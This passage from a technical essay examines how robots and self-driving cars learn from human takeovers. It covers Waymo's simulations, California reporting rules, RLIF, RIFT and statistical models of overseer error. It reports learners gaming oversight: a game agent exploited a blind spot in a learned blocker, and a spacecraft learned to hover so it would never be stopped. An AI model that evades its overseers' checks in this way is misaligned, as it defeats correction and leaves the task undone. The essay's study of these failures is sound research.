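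The argument holds for a robot that learns only from the correction, as in HG-DAgger, but it does not cover learning from the behaviour before the correction. A method that marks the last part of the robot's run as bad will mark good behaviour as bad after every needless takeover. At the published rates, this would happen after almost a quarter of the corrections to the good robot. The problem will tend to grow as the robot improves, because a rising share of takeovers will be needless.

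Even the correction is useful only if the person continues the task. An overseer who stops a robot arm that is working properly because the shift has ended may park it in a corner, and a robot that copied this would learn nothing about the task.

### Known plans and planted faults

The simplest way to know what would have happened without the takeover is to decide the outcome in advance, as the Yale researchers did with their scripted robot. This assumes that the machine would have carried out its plan and that nothing around it would have changed the result. Both assumptions are reasonable for a robot arm on a workbench, but less so for a policy that chooses each movement from what it has just observed, or for a car among other drivers.

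Engineers can also plant faults in a machine that otherwise runs normally. They might make the arm drift towards the wrong hole in a few randomly chosen runs and record when the drift begins. Every takeover after that moment has a known cause, so they can measure both the hit rate and the delay. They cannot measure the false-alarm rate from planted faults, because that requires runs they know would have gone well.

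The method assumes that overseers notice planted faults as readily as natural ones and treat them the same way. This is hard to arrange safely, because a planted fault has to be harmless if the overseer misses it. Engineers will therefore tend to choose mild faults, which are harder to see and less urgent to stop. Overseers who suspect that a fault is planted may also care less about catching it.

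Planted faults also make failures more common, which makes overseers readier to act. If engineers raise the failure rate from 1% to 10%, the rational overseer in the last table would catch 84% of failures during the test, but only 42% in ordinary operation. A hit rate measured with many planted faults will therefore probably be too high. A few faults spread over a long period would affect the overseer less, but the estimate would take longer and be less precise.

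Wang and colleagues suggest another use for deliberate mistakes. A good robot could occasionally make low-stakes ones so that people would make fewer needless corrections. The reason for doing this disappears if they swapped the labels in their paper, because the two robots' rates of needless corrections are then almost equal.

### Simulating the rest of the run

When engineers have no plan to consult, they can simulate what the machine would have done from the moment of takeover. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the self-driving car company Waymo does this. They call any exit from automated driving a *disengagement*, including routine ones. The simulation works in four steps:

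1. It gives the driving software the car's position and motion just before the disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data, and calculates where the car would have gone. The software is the version that the car was running at the time.
2. It checks whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If so, it replaces that recorded path with a model of how a person would have tried to avoid a collision, including a response time and limits on braking and steering.
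4. If the two still touch, analysts estimate how severe the impact would have been.

The third step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. In one of Schwall and colleagues' examples, the car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If a simulation removed the takeover but kept this driver's recorded path, the driver would run into the slowing car, although in reality they would probably have braked.

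The data cover 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, and 65,000 miles without an operator up to September 2020. The cars had 20 actual contacts with other road users, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Another 27 disengagements led to a contact in simulation. In two of the 20 actual cases, the operator had already taken over, and the simulation predicted a somewhat worse impact without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues count those two by their simulated outcomes, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. They expect no severe or life-threatening injuries from any of the 47.

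If the simulations are right, operators prevented 27 contacts and made two others milder. But more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so there must have been over 27,000 in total. By the standard of avoiding contact, nearly all of them were needless. Only a tiny fraction of disengagements had anything to do with safety, so this does not show that the operators were jumpy. Nor does it show that people would have accepted the car's behaviour whenever the simulation showed no contact. The 99.9% would include the frightened passenger's takeover and a takeover from a car about to run a red light at an empty junction.

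The results also depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. In one simulated event, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. The Waymo car stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver had swerved instead, the cars might not have touched, and the takeover would have counted as needless.

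Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their models produce only one response to each situation, though real people vary. Some simulated collisions might never have happened, and some harmless simulations might have ended in a collision with a distracted driver. They suggest assigning probabilities to a range of outcomes instead. The simulations may also miss some contacts because they use the model of human reactions only when the paths already overlap. The model can therefore remove a predicted contact but cannot add one where another driver stayed clear only because of what the operator did.

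Waymo tests parts of the simulation against reality. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company uses closed courses to check, for example, that a simulated car brakes as the real one does. Waymo does not consider simulation alone enough to decide whether a car is ready.

Simulation also creates a milder version of the medical problem, because engineers judge silent runs by real outcomes and takeovers by simulated ones. If the simulator overestimates how often the machine would have failed, engineers will count some needless takeovers as necessary, and the overseer will look more perceptive than they are. Engineers could measure this error by starting simulations partway through silent runs and comparing the predictions with what happened.

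Waymo's simulations need to cover only a few seconds. Simulating what would have happened without the takeover would be much harder when an overseer took over because of slow progress, since the machine might have needed several more minutes to succeed or fail.

### What California asks companies to report

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements annually. The former rule in the California Code of Regulations required companies to describe the circumstances of disengagements, such as whether they happened on a motorway or a rural road. The reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles published in February 2026 covered more than 9 million test miles.

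The DMV has now dropped this requirement under new rules, announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV accepts the industry's argument that test drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons that do not indicate a failure. It no longer regards disengagements as the most meaningful measure of safety.

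The *Order to Adopt* instead requires companies to file monthly reports of takeovers that respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. The requirement starts 120 days after the rules take effect. Each report gives the time, place and cause, and the DMV can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event. Companies must report these failures even if the car avoids a crash in simulation.

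This introduces a third standard of need, based on why the driver took over instead of how the run would have ended or what the driver would have accepted. It excludes many routine takeovers without a simulator. But the company has to decide whether a malfunction prompted each takeover, and outsiders will no longer see the ones it leaves out. The new reports will also omit the frightened passenger's takeover if the car was working as designed.

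Another new report may cover some of the same behaviour when nobody takes over. Companies must report when a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A car that stops just in time to avoid a collision could meet this definition, even if its passenger says nothing.

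### Letting the machine continue

When little is at stake, an engineer can find out what would have happened without the takeover. Overseers could agree in advance that, in a random fifth of low-stakes runs, the arm will continue after they signal a takeover. Each of these runs gives a real outcome and represents five takeovers, as in the medical correction.

The result applies only to runs with similar stakes. People should step in on weaker evidence when a failure would be serious, so a larger share of their high-stakes takeovers may be needless. The procedure could also change how people behave, because an overseer who knows that the arm may ignore a command might signal earlier or stop taking the signal seriously. The test also needs a separate emergency stop button that always works.

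Software agents make this easier. When a programmer interrupts a coding agent, an engineer with permission could copy the project as it stood and let the agent finish in the copy, where its mistakes wouldn't harm the original. This assumes that the agent wouldn't have needed another answer from the programmer, and that the copy includes everything the agent would have used. The finished copy can show whether the agent's code would have worked, but not whether the programmer would have liked it.

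### Asking the overseer afterwards

Only the overseer can say whether they would have accepted the behaviour. Tesla gets part of the answer by prompting drivers to choose a reason after a takeover, because "Critical" and "Discomfort" roughly separate danger from dislike. But the prompt appears while the driver is busy, and the driver has not seen what the car would have done.

In a later review, an engineer could show the overseer a recording that stops just before the takeover and ask whether they would let the car continue. The engineer could then show a simulation of the rest of the run and ask again. If the overseer objects only the first time, they probably took over because they expected a worse outcome. If they still object after seeing the car stop safely, the takeover counts as a hit when the aim is to learn their preferences.

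People may defend their own decisions or let the ending affect how they judge everything before it. The engineer can reduce defensiveness by mixing in silent runs and other people's takeovers without identifying them, and can limit the ending's influence by writing down each person's first answer before showing it. The review still depends on people judging a recording as they would judge the experience itself, and late braking is much less frightening on a screen than in the car.

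## What a machine learns when it is trained to avoid takeovers

Engineers rarely have time to check whether each takeover was needed, so they often train the machine to cause fewer of them, assuming that a machine people leave alone is behaving well. This builds the assumption into the learning algorithm, so any errors in it become errors in the machine's behavior.

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to raise the total reward it expects. Because the total includes later rewards, the program also learns to avoid actions that bring no immediate penalty but lead to one later.

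### Blocking an action and penalising it

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of this training. The researchers wanted programs to learn video games without ever making certain mistakes, such as losing a life on the first level. Two of them watched slowed-down games for about four and a half hours. When a program chose a forbidden action, they blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the program received a penalty. The program also earned points from the game, so the penalties only had to teach it what to avoid.

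A neural network then learned to imitate the researchers' decisions and took over the blocking. In two simple games it prevented every forbidden outcome. The third game, Road Runner, was harder because the program playing it could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The network blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the network did not recognise the danger.

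The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the network. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. A program that gains from forbidden behaviour will tend to find whatever its overseer lets through, so a modest number of wrong labels can do a lot of damage.

Supervision also becomes less productive as the program improves. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues needed 120 examples of forbidden actions and took 0.8 seconds to judge each frame. The program attempted a forbidden action about once in 166 frames, so collecting the examples took a little over four hours. If it had attempted one only every 100,000 frames, as it did later in training, they calculate that the same work would have taken 110 days.

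### A penalty for every takeover

Many robots have no equivalent of a game score. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use takeovers as the only source of reward. The machine's last action before a takeover earns −1, and every other action earns 0. They argue that people can often spot a mistake even when they can't correct it well. For example, a safety driver might slam on the brakes just before a collision, when the car should have avoided the situation altogether.

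Reinforcement learning can pass the penalty back to the original mistake. In the peg episode, the −1 falls on row 200. If each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by 1%, the first row of the drift, 79 steps earlier, gets a value of about −0.45. The first row of the run gets −0.14, although the arm was moving well. But once the arm has steered left at row 121 without a takeover, the value of the early rows rises towards 0, because they can lead to a run without one. The learned values can then indicate roughly where the run went wrong, even though nobody recorded when the drift began.

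Training a machine to avoid takeovers discourages drifting only if drifting reliably leads to a takeover. If a robot arm drifts for three seconds and swings back before a slow overseer reacts, it receives no penalty, so it doesn't learn to stop drifting.

Luo and colleagues assume that takeovers track how poor the machine's actions are. In their model, the overseer compares the value of the machine's action with the value of their own. If the machine's action is worse by more than a margin δ, they take over with probability β, which is above one half. Otherwise they take over with probability 1 − β. Under this assumption, the learned policy satisfies

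V(best) − V(learned) ≤ min{V(best) − V(judge), V(best) − V(controller)} + δε/(1 − γ)

V is the total reward a policy would earn on the real task. The "judge" is the policy the overseer uses as a standard for deciding when to step in, and the "controller" is the policy they follow once they take over. ε measures how often the learned policy acts differently from these two, and γ is the fraction of its weight a reward keeps with each step of delay. A person who judges well but handles the controls badly can therefore still train a good machine.

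The strength of the guarantee depends on the overseer's tolerance. Suppose a machine can earn up to 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so it can earn at most 100 in total. With ε at 0.2 and a margin of 0.5, the last term is 10. With a margin of 5, it is 100, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

The model allows for misses and false alarms, but it makes both equally common in every situation. In simulations, Luo and colleagues typically set β to 0.95. At 20 steps a second, an overseer with that β would interrupt a perfect robot about once a second.

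They tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker, with other programs as overseers. A score of 100 matches a reference expert.

| Overseer's own score as a controller | RLIF, takeovers at poor actions | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

In the last row, the machine ended up far better than its overseer, but only when the takeovers came at informative moments. That overseer was an excellent judge of when to step in, because its value function was trained on data at the 110 level. With a poor judge, trained on data at the 10 level, the score fell from 103 to 34. An overseer with the same poor judgement but excellent control produced a score of 79, though this varied widely between runs.

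Some of the method's success comes from data other than timing. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the learner still scored 75 when an overseer with a score of about 15 took over at random. The timing of these takeovers contained no information about the task, but the learner had started with 50 recorded expert runs, and simply copying demonstrations gave a score of 65.

With a human operator, RLIF took about 20 minutes to teach a real robot arm to insert a peg, and the arm succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95% of attempts. The operator stepped in when the robot appeared to be performing poorly, which is close to the model's assumption about when people intervene.

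### The behaviours that avoid takeovers

Suppose an arm can carry its peg by three routes. The direct route to the left hole is worth 1 to the overseer, a slow detour to the same hole is worth 0.6, and a route to the wrong hole is worth 0. A policy assigns a probability to each route, and the three probabilities add up to 1. On a graph, the possible policies form a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always takes one route, and every other point is a policy that mixes routes.

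Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, extend this picture to machines that make many decisions in a row. They describe a policy by its visit frequencies, meaning how often it reaches each situation s and takes each action a there:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × P(the machine is in s and takes a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. If φ(s, a) is the chance that the overseer takes over when the machine takes action a in situation s, the expected rate of takeovers is

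I(d) = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

The takeover rate is a linear function of the visit frequencies. If one policy has a takeover rate of 20% and another has 40%, a policy with visit frequencies halfway between theirs has a rate of 30%.

The visit frequencies of all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides like a triangle or a cube but usually in many more dimensions. A linear function on such a shape is lowest at a single corner, along a whole edge or across a whole side. Mathematicians call each of these a *face*. The policies with the fewest takeovers therefore make up one face of the polytope, and a learner that only tries to avoid takeovers has no reason to prefer one point on it to another. (The result requires that the machine can use any policy, including random ones. The policies that a particular neural network can represent may form a less tidy shape.)

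An action can be missing from this face even if nobody would take over at that moment, because it may lead to a situation where a takeover is unavoidable. Leaving the action out is the geometric counterpart of passing a penalty back from a later takeover to the actions that led to it.

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an overseer is by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face. If the difference is small, all policies that minimise takeovers will do about equally well. If it is large, a machine can avoid takeovers and still do the task badly.

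The main example is landing a simulated spacecraft. The overseer follows a sensible safety rule and takes over if the craft descends too fast near the ground. A craft trained with RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground. Hovering and landing gently are both on the least-takeover face, but hovering doesn't complete the task.

### How an overseer's errors change the set

The arm with three routes shows how different overseers change the face:

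| Overseer | Takeovers: direct | Takeovers: detour | Takeovers: wrong hole | Policies with fewest takeovers | Spread of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the best route | 0% | 100% | 100% | Direct only | 0 |
| Objects only to the wrong hole | 0% | 0% | 100% | Any mix of direct and detour | 0.4 |
| Cannot tell the holes apart | 0% | 0% | 0% | All policies | 1 |
| Often mistakes the direct route for a collision | 20% | 0% | 100% | Detour only | 0 |

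When an overseer misses mistakes, more policies appear acceptable. An overseer who can't tell the holes apart never takes over when the robot arm heads for the wrong one, so training penalizes that no more than the direct route to the right one. A lapse in attention has the same effect if it always comes at the same point, such as when the arm begins its final approach.

False alarms can remove good policies from the set. The overseer in the last row would accept the direct route after seeing it from a better angle, but the learner abandons it because the detour causes fewer takeovers. The spread of true reward is 0, so this overseer is perfectly informative by Pronovost and colleagues' measure. That measure only compares policies on the face with one another, so it can't detect that the best policy is missing.

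Random errors are less harmful if there is enough data. If the overseer who objects only to the wrong hole lapses in 30% of runs, whatever the route, the takeover rate for the wrong hole falls from 100% to 70%. That is still the highest of the three, so the face does not change. A 10% rate of false alarms on both the direct route and the detour also leaves them tied.

With little data, even random errors can mislead a learner. If an arm has tried the wrong hole only once, there is a 30% chance that the overseer did not take over. If it has tried the direct route three times, there is a 27% chance that the overseer took over needlessly at least once. A learner that then gives up on the direct route will not collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

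### Staying close to an earlier policy

When many policies avoid takeovers equally well, the learner needs another way to choose among them. Pronovost and colleagues propose Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT, which starts from a *prior policy*. This is usually a rough first version that the machine has learned by copying demonstrations. RIFT gives the machine a penalty for each takeover and a smaller penalty for departing from the prior policy:

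maximise the expected sum of γ^t × [−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω × KL(π ‖ π₀)]

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the prior one, and KL measures how much their action probabilities differ in the current situation. ω is the weight of the second penalty and was 0.001 in the landing task. As ω approaches 0, avoiding takeovers comes first, and the prior policy matters only for choosing between options that avoid them equally well.

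Suppose the arm's prior policy takes the direct route 50% of the time, the detour 10% and the route to the wrong hole 40%. An overseer who objects only to the wrong hole gives the learner no reason to prefer the direct route to the detour. RIFT removes the wrong-hole route and keeps the other two in their original proportions, so the arm goes direct in 83% of runs and its average reward rises from 0.56 to 0.93. RLIF, in the form that Pronovost and colleagues analyse, favours randomness among the remaining options, so it would split the runs evenly between the two routes, for an average reward of 0.8.

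Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT never causes more takeovers than the prior policy, and causes fewer unless the prior policy was already on the least-takeover face. This guarantee does not extend to performance on the task. They also prove that if the face contains at least two policies, no rule for choosing one can suit every possible preference, because some reward function makes the chosen policy inferior.

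RIFT therefore fails if the prior policy contains no information about the task. A prior policy that picks actions evenly at random makes RIFT identical to RLIF. In another test, the researchers used a prior policy that had itself learned only from takeovers. That policy succeeded in nearly 50% of runs, and RIFT barely changed the rate because the new takeovers only repeated what the policy had already learned.

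This also limits what RIFT's successes can show about preferences. When it lands the spacecraft, the preference for landing over hovering comes from the demonstrations used to train the prior policy, and the takeovers indicate only which landings to avoid.

### Tests with late and mistaken takeovers

Pronovost and colleagues first varied how bad an action had to be before the overseer stepped in. In the landing task, the value of the machine's action had to fall short of the best available by 5, 3 or 1. RIFT consistently did better than RLIF, and its advantage was greatest when overseers were tolerant and the prior policy was good. They then made the takeovers late or unreliable:

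| Change to the takeovers | Successful runs, RLIF | Successful runs, RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| False alarms in 60% of runs | 56% | 95% |
| False alarms in 95% of runs | 38% | 85% |
| False alarms in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |
| 60% of bad steps missed | 56% | 99% |
| 99% of bad steps missed | 20% | 95% |

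The RLIF figures have wide margins of error, often around 20 percentage points. They also come from a simplified version of the method, in which a takeover ends the run. In their own experiments, Luo and colleagues also gave the learner demonstrations and the overseer's corrective actions.

False alarms hurt RIFT more than misses do because each false alarm ends the run, so the machine gets no data on what would have come next. A miss only weakens the average penalty for a bad action.

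All the overseers were simulated, and their errors were simpler than people's. The simulated overseers missed each bad step independently of the others, so even one that missed 99% of bad steps had a 63% chance of taking over at least once during a bad stretch of 100 steps. By contrast, a person who is reading a message misses the whole stretch.

The simulated delays were also easier for the machine to learn from than real ones. After the machine did something bad, the takeover always came a fixed number of steps later, or at the end of the run if that came first. A person who sees the arm recover may not take over, so the machine can make brief mistakes without triggering a takeover.

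Another test comes closer to a consistent false alarm because its rules for the landing task triggered takeovers even during an expert's normal descent. RIFT learned to approach the ground more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed. It still landed, but its approach reflected the overseer's mistaken objections. An engineer who saw only the finished policy might conclude that the overseer preferred slow landings.

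### Learning when a person would step in

A robot can also learn to predict when a person would take over and ask for help at those moments. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) introduced the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism, which does this after two runs under constant supervision.

The robot learns a score for each action in each situation. The target score is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the robot's action if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. Training also passes scores back from later situations to earlier ones, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. It asks when its score is higher than about 95% of the scores for the situations it has recorded, and takes back control when its action is close enough to the expert's again.

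Cai and colleagues compared methods in a driving simulator, giving each one 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Their method completed 82% of test drives, against 61% for HG-DAgger and 84% for the expert. It didn't need the expert to watch the car between requests, so it collected about 1,900 steps of expert driving, while HG-DAgger collected only 900. That difference may explain part of the gap in completion rates. The timing of the requests probably mattered too, since a rival method that asked for help in unfamiliar or risky situations collected 2,000 steps and completed only 58% of drives.

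The method assumes that people take over when the machine's action differs enough from the one they would take, and that their own action is right. But a real overseer may be content to let a robot grasp a can from a different side than they would. The experiments could not test whether people take over in the way the method assumes, because the experts were neural networks programmed to follow the same rule.

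The larger problem for anyone studying preferences is that the robot now chooses when to hand over control. The timing of a request reflects the robot's prediction, and a lack of takeovers between requests may mean only that nobody was watching. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further and trains a separate agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to return control, with a person as backup. Most of the timing in such a system's log would reveal little about the person.

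### Using the correction as well

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, keep the person in charge of takeovers but also learn from what the person does with the controls. They state three assumptions about the overseer:

- The person's actions are the best ones available.
- The robot's actions that a takeover interrupts are undesirable.
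- Actions that the person leaves alone are compatible with what they want.

During a takeover, the robot keeps calculating the action it would have taken. At each step, the learner gives the person's action a target value of +1 and the robot's proposed action a target value of −1. Both values apply to the same situation, so the learner doesn't have to estimate how far back the fault began. It also trains the policy to copy the person's actions. When the person doesn't take over, the learner estimates the value of the robot's actions from the situations they lead to, rather than training the policy to copy them.

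In tests with human operators, the method trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in under 15 minutes each, including about seven minutes of supervision. The table gives results for moving along a corridor, with 20 attempts at each task, and compares the method with a robot that copied a similar amount of human demonstration.

| Task | Learning from takeovers and corrections | Copying demonstrations |
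|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | 100% | 25% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Emergency stop | 100% | 60% |

On these robots, Peng and colleagues did not test a version that learned only from the stop signal, so the results do not show how much the corrections added. In principle, they should add a good deal. For example, if the spacecraft's overseer took over and landed it, the learner would have direct evidence that hovering was not the goal.

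This method assumes more skill than RLIF, which can tolerate someone who judges well but steers badly. It teaches the robot to copy the bad steering. It also gives the robot's proposed actions a value of −1 when a takeover is needless, even if they were as good as the person's.

The positive value of a correction can also spread back to the behaviour that prompted the takeover. Q-OIL guards against this with a second value function. Peng and colleagues' method has no comparable safeguard, although copying the person's actions may limit the damage.

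## Estimating tolerance, delay, lapses and false alarms together

A machine trained to avoid takeovers learns from a mixture of its overseer's preference, reaction time and attention. Engineers who want to know only the preference also have to estimate reaction time and attention, and an error in one estimate causes errors in the others.

Take a car that drifts sideways in its lane. Its driver has a *tolerance*, the amount of deviation they are content to allow, which is part of their preference. Once the car passes that point, it keeps drifting until the driver has noticed, decided and moved:

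offset at takeover = tolerance + drift speed × delay

Suppose the car drifts at 20 cm per second and the driver takes over 80 cm from the centre of the lane. A tolerant, quick driver who accepts 60 cm and takes 1.0 second would do this. So would a strict, slow driver who accepts 30 cm and takes 2.5 seconds. More takeovers at the same speed would not help, but a faster drift would:

| Drift speed | Tolerant, quick driver | Strict, slow driver |
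|---|---|---|
| 20 cm per second | 80 cm | 80 cm |
| 40 cm per second | 100 cm | 130 cm |

On a graph of offset against speed, the slope of the line is the delay and its value at zero speed is the tolerance. Real takeovers scatter around the line. If their standard deviation at each speed is 20 cm, 32 takeovers at each of these two speeds give a standard error of about 0.25 seconds for the delay and 8 cm for the tolerance.

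### Where the simple equation breaks

The equation assumes that the delay is the same at every speed, but people may notice a fast drift sooner. Suppose a driver with a tolerance of 60 cm has a delay of 1.5 seconds at the lower speed and 0.9 seconds at the higher one. The driver takes over at 90 cm and 96 cm, and the line through those points gives a delay of 0.3 seconds and a tolerance of 84 cm.

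Testing more speeds may not correct this error. We would see these same delays if the driver could not tell that the car had passed their limit until it had gone another 24 cm, and then needed 0.3 seconds to act. Varying the speed can separate tolerance from a delay in seconds, but not from this extra distance, because the distance is the same at every speed.

Drivers may also respond to where the car will be h seconds from now, which makes the slope of the line the delay minus h. A driver who looks 1.5 seconds ahead and takes 1.0 second to act has a slope of −0.5 seconds, so they take over closer to the centre when the car drifts faster.

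The delays that Mole and colleagues measured suggest that real drivers do something like this. The delays were about 53% of the available time when the car would have left the road in three seconds, and about 59% when it would have left in six. The drifts followed roughly the same path at different speeds, so drivers let the car get nearer to the edge when the drift was slow. A fixed tolerance with a fixed delay predicts the opposite, and fitting the simple equation to these drivers would give a negative delay.

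The road itself causes another problem. Suppose it ends 120 cm from the centre, and a driver with a tolerance of 60 cm has delays of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 seconds equally often:

| Drift speed | Offsets at takeover | Average of recorded takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm per second | 68, 76, 84 and 92 cm | 80 cm |
| 40 cm per second | 76, 92 and 108 cm (the car leaves the road before the fourth) | 92 cm |

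The slowest reaction at the higher speed never appears as a takeover. The remaining data give an estimated delay of 0.6 seconds and a tolerance of 68 cm, but the true averages are 1.0 second and 60 cm. The driver looks quicker and more tolerant than they are because slow reactions are missing at the higher speed, where they would have had the largest effect.

### Silence as incomplete information

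The missing takeover still left some information. The driver had not acted by the time the car reached the edge, so if they were attending, their delay was more than 1.5 seconds. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*, because they know only that the event had not happened by a certain time. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study patients who are still alive when a trial ends, combines censored observations with complete ones. It relies on two quantities:

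- The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t.
- The *hazard* is the rate at which the event happens at time t among cases in which it has not happened yet.

A takeover at time t gives the waiting time exactly. An episode that ends at time T without a takeover contributes S(T), the probability of waiting at least that long, to the likelihood.

Wang and Zhou used a hazard model to estimate the chance of a takeover in each quarter-second as a car closed in on the vehicle ahead. Episodes that ended without a takeover still contributed all their quarter-seconds. Their main collection consists of 20-second clips centred on takeovers, so they had to add episodes in which the assistance stayed on, taken from the same drives. Survival analysis can't recover such episodes from a log that saves only takeovers.

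Standard methods also assume that the reason an episode ended is unrelated to when the event would have occurred. Wang and Zhou state this assumption when they estimate how long danger lasts after a takeover, and they warn that it may fail because the recording can lose track of the vehicle ahead for reasons related to the traffic. In a study of takeovers, the assumption would also fail if an automatic brake tended to stop the car just before the driver would have acted.

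### One formula for takeovers and silences

A joint model needs a rule for how takeovers and silences arise. Let τ be the tolerance, v the drift speed and t the time since the drift began, so the car passes the tolerance at time τ/v. The model has three parts:

- With probability 1 − λ the overseer attends throughout the episode. They then act after a random delay, which has probability density f and survival function S.
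- With probability λ they lapse and stay silent.
- An attentive overseer also makes needless takeovers at a small constant rate, μ per second.

The probability density of a takeover at time t is

(1 − λ) × e^(−μt) × [f(t − τ/v) + μ × S(t − τ/v)]

The factor e^(−μt) is the probability that no needless takeover happened before time t. Inside the brackets, f accounts for a takeover prompted by the drift, and μ × S accounts for a needless takeover that happens before the drift prompts one. Until the car passes the tolerance, f is 0 and S is 1, so any takeover is needless.

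Silence until the episode ends at time T has the probability

λ + (1 − λ) × e^(−μT) × S(T − τ/v)

The overseer either lapsed or paid attention but did not act in time. Multiplying the terms for all the episodes gives the *likelihood*, which measures how well a set of values fits the whole log. The analyst looks for the values that make the likelihood largest.

Let λ be 10% and μ be 0.004, or one needless takeover in about four minutes of attentive watching. That is close to what Mole and colleagues' drivers did. They took over before the fault had begun in 2.5% of trials, and the faults began between five and nine seconds into a trial. For simplicity, let the delays follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, although real delays are usually skewed. The two drivers from the start of the section then compare as follows:

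| Episode | Tolerant, quick driver | Strict, slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover at 80 cm, drift of 20 cm per second | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Takeover at 100 cm, drift of 40 cm per second | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Silence until the road ends at 120 cm, drift of 40 cm per second | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The slow drift does not favour either account. The takeover in the fast drift favours the tolerant, quick driver by 5.7 to 1, and an engineer who ignored silence would settle on those odds. The silent episode favours the strict, slow driver by 3.9 to 1, which reduces the combined odds to about 1.5 to 1 for the tolerant, quick driver.

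The silent episode is weaker evidence because the driver could have been looking away. If the driver is the tolerant, quick one, there is a 52% chance that the silence was a lapse. A gaze camera could settle this. If the driver was not watching, the silence would be no evidence about tolerance, and the odds would return to 5.7 to 1 in favour of the tolerant, quick driver. If the driver was watching, the odds would be about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the strict, slow one. The same three episodes can therefore support opposite conclusions about what the driver wants, depending on whether the driver was watching, which most logs don't record.

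### What each unknown is confused with

The formula treats the delay and the rate of needless takeovers as separate quantities, but in the CUSUM rule both depend on the overseer's threshold and view. A fuller model would calculate both from the overseer's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), so the rate of needless takeovers would help explain the delays.

| Unknown | What it is confused with | Data that separate them |
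|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Delay | Drifts at several speeds, with a recorded onset |
| Tolerance | The distance needed to see a drift | A clearer view of the same drifts, or a later review of recordings |
| Sensitivity | Criterion | Planted faults of several sizes, mixed with runs known to be good |
| Criterion | Effort, or pressure not to interrupt | Changed payoffs, or an easier way to take over |
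| Delay | Deliberate waiting | Planted faults, with and without an instruction to act at once |
| Lapse rate | High tolerance, or holding back | Gaze records and faults too large for anyone to accept |
| Belief about the base rate | The relative cost of misses and false alarms | Changed payoffs, or asking the overseer |

Changing the payoffs can separate an overseer's beliefs from their costs, because money gives both kinds of error a common unit. A rational overseer's β is the odds they assign to a run being good, multiplied by the ratio of a false alarm's cost to a miss's cost. Suppose an overseer's β is 0.5. If a $1 fine for each miss lowers β to 0.4, the fine must have raised the cost of a miss by a quarter, from $4 to $5. If the $1 fine is instead imposed on each false alarm and β rises from 0.5 to 1.0, a false alarm must originally have cost $1. With original costs of $1 for a false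 alarm and $4 for a miss, a β of 0.5 means the overseer believed that good runs outnumbered bad ones by 2 to 1.

People usually adjust their criterion too little, which would distort the answer. If the fine for misses had lowered β only to 0.45, the same calculation would give a miss a value of $9. An engineer should therefore also ask overseers how often they expect the machine to fail, and check whether the two answers match.

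Lapses are easiest to measure with faults that an attentive overseer could not miss. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of how faint a light mice can detect, estimates the lapse rate from flashes about 16 times as intense as those used to find the threshold. A miss at that intensity has little to do with eyesight. For a car, the equivalent would be a swerve towards the edge of an empty test track.

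Even then, an error on an easy case need not be a lapse. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they persist however strong the signal is, because even the easiest case in an experiment may be too hard for someone with poor sensitivity. Another study's title states a further difficulty: *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*. An overseer embarrassed by a needless takeover may hesitate over the next fault, and an analyst could mistake that hesitation for inattention.

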